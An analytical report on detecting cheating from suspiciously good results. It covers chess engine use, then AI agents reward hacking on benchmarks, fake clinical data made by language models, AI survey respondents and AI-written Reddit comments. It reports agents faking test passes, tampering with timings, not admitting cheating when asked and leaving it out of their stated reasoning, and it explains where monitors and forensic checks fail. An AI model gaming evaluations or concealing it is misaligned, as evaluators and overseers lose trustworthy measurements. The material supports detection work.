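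The best-known dispute began in September 2022, when Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, beat the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen then posted a message hinting that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating online at 12 and 16 but denied doing so since. Regan analysed Niemann's recent games at the organisers' request and found them within the expected range for his rating. Regan did not claim this cleared Niemann, but he was "dismayed" that Carlsen had gone after Niemann without apparent statistical evidence.

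A month later, the website Chess.com issued a report that accused Niemann of cheating in over 100 games on the internet. It pointed to Regan's support for some of its conclusions, and Niemann cited him too when he sued Carlsen and Chess.com for defamation. Regan said that the lawsuit had "overstretched" his statements and that he largely agreed with the report. His finding about St. Louis is compatible with the report's conclusions because they concern different games. Chess.com also has evidence that the moves of an in-person game can't provide, such as how long a player takes over each move and whether they switch to another window.

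According to a FIDE official, the federation had never punished a player on statistics alone as of 2022. The cases therefore support using Regan's method alongside other evidence, but they provide little evidence about whether a high score justifies the presumption of cheating it now creates.

### Does it matter when the good moves come?

Turk and Polson identify two gaps in Regan's method. The z-score adds up matches across all positions, so it doesn't show which positions the player got right. It also assumes a fixed set of games, so checking the same player after every round raises the chance of a false alarm.

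To see why the sum matters, imagine a player who uses an engine in the hardest positions and deliberately plays worse in easier ones. If the total number of matches equals an honest player's, so does the z-score. Turk and Polson look for this by recording the difficulty of each position (c) and the quality of the player's move (q) in order. They then calculate a quantity called the Lévy area:

A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁)

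It is positive when good moves tend to come just after hard positions, and it averages about zero for an honest player.

A can be zero even when help improves the move in the hard position itself, a serious weakness that the paper does not discuss. For example, if two successive positions have difficulties of 1 and 3, and the player's moves have qualities of 1 and 3, the two products are 1 × 3 and 3 × 1, which cancel. The simulated cheaters improve one move after the position becomes difficult, which is the pattern the formula detects, but a real player would more naturally ask the engine about the hard position itself.

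The method handles repeated checks more convincingly. After each game, it calculates a p-value and converts it into a multiplier for the evidence. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 4.45, while one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. The organiser raises an alarm when the running product reaches 100. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, an honest player's product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how many games the organiser checks. In one simulated match, two very surprising games each multiplied the evidence by almost 18, and the product passed 100 at the tenth game.

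That guarantee covers one player at a time and depends on an accurate model of that player's honest games. An organiser who watches 1,000 players this way could still accuse up to ten innocent ones on average. Turk and Polson suggest averaging the evidence across players to control false accusations, but a high average would not show which player had cheated.

All the tests used simulated games. The method raised no alarms in 400 honest matches or in another 400 modelled on Hikaru Nakamura, a grandmaster whose winning streak had led to accusations of cheating. Over 60 games, it caught 98% of the most heavily assisted players, typically after 14 games, but only 46% of those with moderate help and less than 3% of those with mild help. In a separate simulation of 40-game matches, it rarely detected players who used an engine for five or fewer of the 40 moves in each game. It detected 79% of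 those who used one for 12 moves and all of those who used one for 20.

They also tried combining the Lévy areas with overall totals like Regan's. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen game with cheating looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Simulated cheater | Overall totals | Lévy areas | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
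| A little help on every move | 100% | 59% | 99% |
| Same totals, but good moves after hard positions | 49% | 95% | 94% |

The combined version is clearly the best choice if real cheaters resemble these two, but it is unclear how closely they do. The researchers made the second kind by rearranging the quality scores within honest games, which a real player can't always do, since some positions offer no way to play badly. The simulated honest players are also questionable, because the one based on Carlsen matches the engine on 47% of moves, whereas Regan's figures suggest about 61% for a player of that strength. Differences between engines and settings might explain some of the gap.

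The alarm level is also much more lenient than FIDE's. Turk and Polson estimate the number of games needed for an alarm as ln(1/α)/g, where α is the allowed false positive rate and g is the average growth per game in the logarithm of the evidence. For heavily assisted players, g is 0.313, so an alarm takes about 15 games with α at 1% and about 48 with FIDE's in-person standard of 1 in 3.5 million.

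### Why chess is favourable ground

Few monitored systems suit this kind of detection as well as chess does. An engine can evaluate every move a player makes, and it plays so much better than humans that close agreement with it is some evidence of computer help. Organisers also have records of millions of old games, including each player's rating, the positions and the moves. Regan can therefore estimate what a player of a given strength would normally do, and use randomly assembled sets of games to check that his scores for honest players follow the bell curve.

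It also helps that human ability usually changes slowly, but young players can improve faster than their ratings. The pandemic made this worse because official ratings froze for years while people kept learning. Over the range Regan gives, expected agreement rises by about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 rating points. For a player whose rating is 300 points too low, this would add about nine unexplained matching moves in 200 positions, or 1.3 to the z-score. Regan had to estimate the true strength of young players to correct for this. He notes that the Niemann dispute exposed a lack of studies on how fast a player can normally climb from 2465 to 2700.

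A software team that suspects a hidden agent usually has much less to compare its results against than chess investigators do. It may know how often its nightly check used to pass, but not how likely each programmer was to fix each fault without help. Often no program can rank every possible repair the way an engine ranks chess moves. And if the team openly uses AI, a hidden agent built on the same model might produce results of the quality the team already expects.

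## Do suspiciously high scores reveal AI agents that cheat on tests?

Developers, research groups and governments test AI agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Some agents get high scores by reward hacking, and evaluators have sometimes caught them because a score looked too good. This evidence concerns AI agents directly, unlike nearly all the evidence from finance and chess. But catching these agents is easier than finding a hidden one, because the evaluators know which agent did the work and usually have a transcript of its messages, its commands and their output. When a score looks suspicious, they can read the transcript to see how the agent got it.

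### Two ways of finding the same cheats

METR looked for cheating in two ways in its 2025 study because it had two kinds of task. RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, has open-ended scores, so staff could pick out the unusually high ones and read those runs. In its other set, HCAST, many tasks are pass or fail and no score can go above 1, so a run that cheats can get the same top score as an honest success. For these tasks, METR had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts and report suspected cheating.

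METR then compared the two methods on one collection of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New):

| | AI monitor found it | AI monitor missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score check found it | 2 | 1 |
| Score check missed it | 2 | Unknown |

The score check found three of the five known cases, and the monitor found four, including two of those three. If the monitor also caught two-thirds of all the cases, there were six in total, and both methods missed one. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the true total would be higher if some cheats are hard for both methods to spot, as is probably the case. METR thinks its counts may be a significant underestimate.

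Both methods also had a very high false positive rate, so METR used them only as screens and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. That review can be difficult too, because a reader may need to know the task well to tell a clever optimisation from a cheat.

### What the score leaves out

METR noticed from high scores that o3 had cheated on three groups of RE-Bench tasks. Staff then read every run on those tasks and found far more reward hacking than the high scores had revealed, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. In one task, agents often tried to read answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, though whether it is cheating is debatable.

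CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the same pattern when it searched the transcripts of its past evaluations. Attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that each hide a secret string, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the string instead of solving the puzzle. None guessed right, so the scores showed no sign of the guessing.

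Successful cheating can be just as hard to detect when each task is scored pass or fail. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of the 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with code changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault. Those five passes raised its score by one percentage point. If an honest agent would pass 60% of such tasks, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the cheating adds less than 0.5 to the z-score, which is too little for any test on the total score to detect.

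Cheating may also succeed but earn only a modest score. Shetty and Jain (2025) looked for such cases on GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make real software run faster. They gave an AI judge the agent's changes, a human expert's changes and a description of what counts as gaming the test. The judge classed about 30% of attempts as reward hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that still passed the correctness tests. The hack rate fell when they demanded larger speedups, and was between 1% and 5% at the benchmark's normal standard of 95% of the expert's speedup.

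They conclude that most cheats rely on crude tricks that fail a demanding standard. That is probably right, but it doesn't make a high score trustworthy. They calculate the hack rate as a share of all attempts, and honest successes also become rarer as the standard rises. Suppose an agent meets the standard on 10% of tasks, but 30% of those successes are fake. Its hack rate is only 3%. Removing the hacks moved o3 from second place to sixth in the GSO ranking.

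### A ceiling set by the hardware

On some tests, an evaluator can calculate the highest score possible without cheating. The clearest examples are tests that score an AI model on how fast its programs run on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems. The agent can cheat by interfering with the timing or by skipping the work. In one of METR's examples, o3's program used an answer that the scoring system had already computed, and appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

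Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* shows how to check such a claim. KernelBench is a widely used benchmark of this kind. Its example is a program that multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, on Nvidia's H100 chip. Each entry in the answer takes about 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, and there are 4,096² entries:

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations

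At the number format in the example, the chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second:

137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

The chip also has to read both tables from memory and write the answer, about 96 megabytes in all. At 3.35 terabytes a second, that takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the minimum total time is the longer of the two, 0.138 milliseconds. If a program reports less than that, something is wrong.

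This calculation doesn't rely on an estimate of ordinary performance, which makes it much stronger than a z-score. The limit assumes a perfectly efficient program, so the lab also recommends a closer look at any result that comes very near it. The least secure assumption is that the program uses the standard method of multiplying such tables, which takes 137 billion operations. Since 1969, mathematicians have known methods that need fewer multiplications. In practice, the extra steps in these methods use up much of the saving, but the limit still depends on the method as well as the chip.

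A hardware limit can't catch a cheat that reports a time slower than the limit. Suppose the best honest program takes 0.20 milliseconds. A cheat that reports 0.15 milliseconds would look like an impressive 25% improvement and would still be above the limit.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculated limits automatically for 235 problems taken from real AI models. They work at Nvidia, which makes the chips. Their score compares a program's running time t with the limit and with the time of an existing good program, the baseline:

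score = 1 / (1 + (t − limit) / (baseline − limit))

A program scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. The AI agents' programs had a median score of 0.732. For a problem with a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, that score corresponds to a running time of about 68 microseconds. A cheating agent could therefore claim any time between 50 and 68 microseconds and beat the median score without breaking the limit.

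When a program does break the limit, Lin and colleagues check the limit as well as the program. Their software uses only the size of the data, not the values, so a program might beat the limit without cheating if the data contain a lot of repetition. In an extreme case from KernelBench, one pattern in the tasks turned a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, then averaged the shares. The average of n such shares is always 1/n, so a program could return the right answer every time without doing any of the listed work. Whether that is reward hacking or good mathematics depends on what the evaluator wanted to measure.

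The checks in SOL-ExecBench flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. These checks include inspecting the code and watching the program run, so the figure doesn't show how many cheats the limits alone would have caught.

KernelBench also has a cruder check, which warns the evaluator when a program runs more than ten times faster than the reference version. Its developers use this as a rule of thumb until they have a limit for each problem. The threshold seems lenient, since KernelBench's own guide, *Evaluation*, calls any speedup above two times "highly unlikely". A cheating program that appeared to be five times faster would not trigger the warning. Speedup is also a poor substitute for a limit, because a program can be ten times faster than a slow reference and still take ten times longer than the hardware requires. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10)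 between a program's speedup over the reference and how close it came to the limit.

Even a physically impossible score can expose cheating only if someone checks for it. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that such scores got past the automatic checks in live programming competitions.

### When one score jumps

Most tests have no hardware limit, but an evaluator can compare a model's score with its results on other tests. Poolside, a company that develops AI models for programming, did this when its model's score on one benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend. Scores on other benchmarks didn't rise to match, which led the company to a hidden source of answers.

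The size of the jump makes luck unlikely. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, for example, a rise from 50% to 60% is about three standard deviations. A real improvement in the model could also cause a large jump, but if the model had become better at programming in general, related benchmarks should have improved too. Still, an honest cause, such as a correction to the scoring software, can affect just one benchmark, so Poolside's comparison was a reason to investigate but did not settle what had happened. The comparison would also have shown nothing if the model had used the hidden answers from the start, or on every benchmark at once.

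Evaluators can confirm a suspicion of cheating by removing the source of the answers and running the test again, much as Chicago retested its suspicious classes. CAISI's *Background* reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

In June 2026 cheating made an entire evaluation hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had for any public model tested with the same software, and the answer depended on what it did with those runs:

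| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these three ways of scoring runs where the model cheated is clearly right. Counting them as failures is too harsh if the model could have done the task honestly, and counting them as successes is too generous if it couldn't. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

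METR judged what was plausible from the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing ones. This approach is sensible, but a trend only suggests where the limit is, and honest work has exceeded supposed limits before. A model that really had improved that much would have looked equally implausible at first.

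### How common is cheating?

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents cheat when they have an easy opportunity. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, but contains a clue leading to something the agent should not use, such as another candidate's answer. Only acting on the clue counts as cheating, and in some tasks a failed attempt counts too. Of nine current agents, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average rate across ten categories, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. One category measures how far an agent bends its estimates towards the user's opinion, so the average is not purely a cheating rate.

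Cheating rates depend heavily on the task, the instructions and the software the agent runs in, so they aren't fixed properties of the models. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on every professional office task but on only 2% of board games. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's average rate from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when it ran in general-purpose agent software instead of its developer's own.

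CheatBench also shows how loosely cheating and scores can be connected. In its drawing contest, every valid entry stays in sixth place. An agent that reads the secret marking criteria gets the same rank as one that doesn't, so a check for high scores can't distinguish them. In a jigsaw task, by contrast, the checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted eight-digit number. An agent is very unlikely to guess that number, so an accepted answer almost certainly means that it cheated. Phan and colleagues judged most categories by what the agent did, not by its score.

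Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) planted no clues, but its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat in at least some hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear trend between capability and cheating, whereas Phan and colleagues found that two older models cheated less than current ones, partly because they noticed fewer of the planted clues.

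According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring at least eight hours involved cheating. CAISI's rates are much lower, but Hamin and Edelman, who wrote its overview, give them as lower bounds.

| Evaluation | What counts as a case | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, three benchmarks | Transcripts in which cheating solved the task | At least 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and type of cheating |
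| METR, o3 on HCAST | Runs with reward hacking | 0.7% |
| AISI, GPT-5.4 | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 14.1% |
| METR, tasks of eight hours or more | Successful runs that involved cheating | At least 16% |
| GSO | Attempts that an AI judge classed as hacks | About 30% |
| CheatBench | Average across ten categories, with planted opportunities | 11.2% to 77.9% |

These figures differ partly because they count different things and partly because the tasks differ. METR found reward hacking by o3 more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, which implies a rate of at least 30% on RE-Bench. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. METR also searched some of the RE-Bench tasks more thoroughly, so part of the gap may be due to better detection.

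To interpret a good result, an evaluator needs to know what share of successes are fake, and only METR's figure for long tasks measures that directly. That figure may not apply to other models or tasks. CheatBench's rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task includes a planted opportunity to cheat. Phan and colleagues point out that a low rate doesn't prove honesty either, since the agent may take opportunities they didn't plant.

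### How evaluators search transcripts

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a search tool that CAISI built because it had far too many transcripts for people to read. Three AI models review each transcript. They get the agent's score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each reviewer names any cheating it finds, points to the relevant messages, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a detection if the three reviewers' average confidence is at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

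Reading a random sample of transcripts would not have been enough, because successful cheating appeared in only about 0.3% of them on Cybench. Someone who read 100 at random would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one case.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that are too suspicious, because people can remove false alarms later but can't recover a type of cheating that the tool never flags. The reviewers were much more reliable when they knew the intended solution. Without it, they tended to mistake unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating. Clarifying the rules in the task instructions also reduced false alarms, because some of the original rules were ambiguous about what the agent could do.

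Cheating can also be hard to find in transcripts. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not reliably admit it. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models that wrote out their reasoning as they worked often cheated without mentioning it there. A reviewer therefore has to understand the agent's actions, which gets harder as tasks get longer and agents become more skilled.

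Reviewers also flag honest work as cheating. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes its author's entries in METR's public challenge to write a fast GPU program, in which an AI model checks entries for cheating. The reviewer's written comments called one program legitimate, but the system still rejected it as reward hacking. That program scored slightly lower than the author's earlier version, so any cheating had not improved the score.

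### What a high score adds

When evaluators can read the transcripts, a high score is no longer the main evidence of cheating, but it still helps them decide what to read. Evaluators already collect scores, and an unusual one can point to a weakness in the task that many runs have tried to exploit. METR used high scores this way on RE-Bench, and found the failed attempts to exploit such weaknesses only after staff read the other runs on the same tasks.

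Checking scores can also help find cases that a reviewer misses. One of METR's five known cases had an unusually high score but got past the AI monitor, so adding the score check to the monitor raised the number found from four to five. METR has since suggested that much better monitors are feasible, and one might have found the fifth case without the score check. Checking against hardware limits should stay useful for longer, because a reported time that the chip cannot achieve needs explaining even when every reviewer thinks the code looks honest.

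Scores also help AI reviewers in a more ordinary way. CAISI's reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the result. They could then look for successes that differed from the intended solution, which are a better sign of cheating than success alone.

An impossible score is much stronger evidence of a problem than an ordinary score is of honesty. In two of METR's five cases, the scores did not stand out, and the failed cheating attempts CAISI reported did not affect the results. An evaluator who reads only the high-scoring transcripts will miss these cases, so AI reviewers should read every transcript, and evaluators should use the scores to decide which runs people look at first.

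A team that suspects a hidden agent may have no transcript. With scores alone, METR's list would have included three of the five cheats, along with honest runs it could not have ruled out.

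## Can the tests find AI-made answers and data presented as human?

The evaluators who caught agents cheating on tests already knew that an AI had done the work. Readers of a clinical trial, a survey response or an internet forum argument normally assume that a person produced it. Researchers have passed off AI work as human in all three settings, so this evidence concerns AI directly. But people told the AI what to do each time, so it doesn't show how an agent would behave if it intervened on its own.

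### Invented patients

In November 2023, researchers in Italy reported that they had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to invent a clinical trial. The trial compared two kinds of cornea transplant for keratoconus, a disease that distorts the front of the eye. They gave the model detailed rules for 300 eyes from 250 patients, and it generated the data by running code. The results wrongly indicated that one operation was better than the other, according to AI Scholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023).

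*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, a post on the blog Science Surf, describes seven flaws found in the forged data with a quick script. The data had no missing values, which almost never happens in a real trial. Some patients' names didn't match their sex, many patients were exactly 17 years old, and surgeons had apparently carried out planned operations at weekends. The entries for patients with two treated eyes made no sense, one measure of eyesight took only five different values, and some digits appeared too often.

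Only the missing values are clearly too good. Most of the other flaws are mistakes about people and hospitals, which a reviewer could spot without statistics. The measurements mostly followed neat bell curves. The blogger saw no major fault in how they were related, but had no genuine dataset to compare them with.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues tested whether better instructions could remove such signs. They had a newer model, GPT-4o, produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. Of 304 forensic checks on these datasets, 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. They then built a custom version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding those signs and had it produce 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%) on the new datasets found signs of fabrication, and four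 datasets passed as authentic.

Three signs each turned up 12 times in the first batch, apparently once per dataset: names that didn't match the patient's sex, baseline visits at weekends, and very weak correlations between measurements. Measurements of the same patient should often be related, but in these data they barely were, perhaps because the model generated each column separately. A test only for data that agree too well would have missed these weak correlations.

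The second batch of forgeries may have done at least as well on the checks as genuine data would. If each check wrongly flags genuine data 5% of the time, a common setting, genuine datasets would fail about 15 of 304 checks. With about 25 independent checks per dataset, only 27%, or about three in 12, would pass them all. The second batch did slightly better than that. The true false positive rate could be lower, since real hospitals rarely get a patient's age wrong, but the reported comparison is between two batches of forgeries, so it doesn't show how often genuine data would fail.

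Access to real statistics also helps a forger. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o produced data that aligned closely with a real set of surgical records after researchers gave it summary statistics from those records. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's*, by contrast, the invented thesis data were good enough to use as an example, but several variables had "not entirely realistic" distributions.

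All these forgeries came from models released in 2023 and 2024. Current models write much better code and would probably make fewer such mistakes even without special instructions. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 review, concludes that synthetic datasets still largely escape automatic detection. Investigators who can look beyond the data have an easier job because, as the Science Surf blogger points out, an invented trial has no study registry entry and no backup copy of its records.

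### A survey respondent that passes the checks

Online surveys have a similar problem, since researchers rarely meet the people who answer them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys while pretending to be a person. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model. It received a random persona for each survey, including age, income and level of education, and kept a record of its earlier answers to keep its answers consistent.

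Survey researchers use attention checks to catch people who aren't reading the questions. Westwood had an AI agent answer 20 of these checks as each of 300 personas, and it made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. The agent also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for an AI but very hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. To save time, Westwood ran these trials without the part of the system that imitates typing and mouse movements, so the pass rate doesn't show whether the agent would pass checks on how respondents behave.

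Some of the agent's answers were still too good. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. Its answers about home ownership were too regular. None of its personas under 30 owned a home, compared with 94.3% of those over 65. A real sample would include some young homeowners, though Westwood presents this pattern as a sign of realism. The survey company Verasight reports in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) that it looks for implausible accuracy, but its own account of its methods doesn't establish how well they work.

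The agent's near-perfect pass rate would make a sample made up entirely of such agents stand out, but one perfect score is weak evidence. Suppose human respondents pass each attention check 95% of the time, independently. A person then has a 36% chance of passing all 20. A sample of 300 people, however, should make about 300 errors, and the agent's ten errors would be about 17 standard deviations below that. Real errors cluster in careless people, so the true gap is fewer standard deviations, but it would still be noticeable.

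The tests would not find a few agents among real people. Westwood calculates that 10 to 52 agents favouring one candidate could have changed who was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. Under the same assumptions, replacing 52 respondents in a poll of that size with agents would raise the pass rate by only 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.3 standard deviations.

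### Do AI answers vary less than human ones?

The tests can often find AI-made answers if a researcher compares whole samples. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) matched 14,000 AI respondents to real participants in the European Social Survey. Each AI respondent received one participant's characteristics and answered 15 attitude questions. Measured on the same scale, those characteristics accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the AI answers as in the human ones. The AI tends to give the answer typical of a profile, even though real people with that profile disagree with each other.

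The AI answers also differed from each other in fewer ways. The human answers had nearly ten effective dimensions, roughly the number of independent ways in which respondents differed, while the AI answers had about five. Asking the models again for the same persona didn't close this gap, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona left unexplained.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found something similar with 37 models, including recent ones, using a questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. The standard deviation of each respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the AI and 1.19 for the humans. A simple classifier separated every model's answers from the human ones, with a median score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the classifier needed labelled examples, which a researcher facing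 an unknown agent usually lacks.

AI answers can also vary more than human ones. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a study of 43 models whose answers to the American Community Survey were systematically more spread out than human answers. A test for answers that are too alike would have missed them. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) checks for both too little and too much variation by comparing how often AI and human respondents repeat an earlier answer. It treats too much repetition as excess consistency and too little as excess variability.

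### Detecting one respondent at a time

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested whether regularity can expose a single AI respondent. They took three surveys from before 2020, when the respondents were certainly human, and had AI agents imitate individual participants. Programs designed to recognise AI writing did little better than guessing.

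The agents' behaviour across the whole survey was more revealing. In a survey of PhD students, an agent's answers varied less in length than a person's, with a standard deviation of 33% of the average length, compared with 67% for people. In a survey about mental health, agents typically answered ten open questions, while people typically answered two. The agents also wrote fewer very short answers and kept slightly closer to the question.

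Wang and colleagues combined these four signs into one score, which needs only five responses known to be human. For each sign, the score measures how far a respondent is from the median of the five, in the direction expected of AI, and divides by how far those five typically are from their own median:

score = largest of (distance from the human median / typical human distance)

Suppose the human median for variation in length is 0.67 and people typically differ from it by 0.15. A respondent at 0.33 then scores 0.34 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.3, on that sign. The test uses the largest of the four scores, so an agent can't pass by looking normal on just one sign.

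At a 5% false positive rate, the method caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. At a 1% rate, it caught 15.5%. These are useful improvements, but most agents still went undetected. On the shortest survey, the method caught only 0.8% of agents at the 1% rate, which is no better than flagging respondents at random.

Records of how respondents filled in the survey can be far more decisive. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI agents through a survey 40 times each. No single check caught every agent, but three together would have caught all 360 runs. A record of pasted text caught two agents every time, Google's reCAPTCHA service caught two others every time, and a hidden instruction caught the remaining five every time. This result doesn't establish how often the checks would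 wrongly flag a person, and people do sometimes paste text.

Of the content and timing measures, written answers best separated the agents from people. But Rilla and colleagues compared each agent's average with the average of 3,242 human participants, so their result applies to groups of responses and doesn't give an error rate for judging one person.

### AI use in real surveys

Real participants who use AI don't necessarily look unusually good. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on two recruitment sites and identified likely AI users from copying and pasting and from their own admissions. The likely AI users' written answers were longer and more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for everyone else. But only 67.4% of them passed a reading comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. They may have used AI for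 the written answers and answered the rest carelessly.

Sometimes the wording alone reveals AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study in which up to 45% of submissions showed clear signs of AI. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

Estimates of how many respondents are AI agents differ widely. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports rates of 1% or less on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the rate was 11% to 16%. Prolific, a vendor that recruits survey participants, funded the second study,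 employs its lead author and supplied the detection tool.

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's tool identified all 125 AI responses in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. Even with no errors in 124 cases, the false positive rate could be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence. Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can verify the tool. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that he withheld his code. They also argue that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. One coauthor works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

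The responses flagged in the vendor's study were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they probably came from older, scripted bots. When the researchers ran three AI chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures. A screen for unusually good answers would therefore have missed the bots and flagged the chatbots, probably along with the most careful people. Screening for poor answers can also flag people by mistake. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English.

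### Persuasive strangers on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post opinions for others to argue against and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts without telling the forum. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a person reviewed the comments before posting. A diagram reproduced by the technology company VIVE shows that several models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a knockout tournament selected the most persuasive one.

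The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers' draft paper put the AI's success at three to six times the human rate. The researchers also wrote in the draft that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The experiment came to light only because the researchers told the moderators afterwards.

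A test on success rates could have flagged the accounts if someone had known to group them together. Their 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%. If an ordinary user earns a delta for 2.5% of comments, about a third of that rate, the same number of comments should have earned about 45 deltas. The actual total is 14 standard deviations above that.

Far fewer comments, about 300, would have been enough. If the moderators accept one false positive in 1,000, they can raise an alarm at 18 deltas. An ordinary user would average about eight deltas in that many comments and the AI accounts about 23, so the test would catch the AI about 90% of the time. If the AI did six times as well as ordinary users, about 80 comments would be enough.

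But the comments came from dozens of accounts. If there were 36, each would have posted about 50 comments. For that many comments, the threshold for an alarm has to be seven deltas, and an AI account would have only about a 9% chance of reaching it. The test would therefore flag about three of the 36 accounts. An ordinary user would have about a 1 in 4,200 chance of reaching seven deltas, so on a forum with 10,000 equally active users, the test would also raise two or three false alarms.

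The null model is also too simple, because people differ in how well they argue. A skilled human debater could easily succeed three times as often as the average user, and the number of deltas would not distinguish that person from an AI. The moderators would have needed other evidence, such as signs that one operator controlled several accounts.

### What exposed the AI in each setting

| Setting | Unusual quality | Unusual uniformity | Other evidence |
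| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical data | No missing values | Repeated digits, but relations between measurements that were too weak | Wrong names, operations at weekends |
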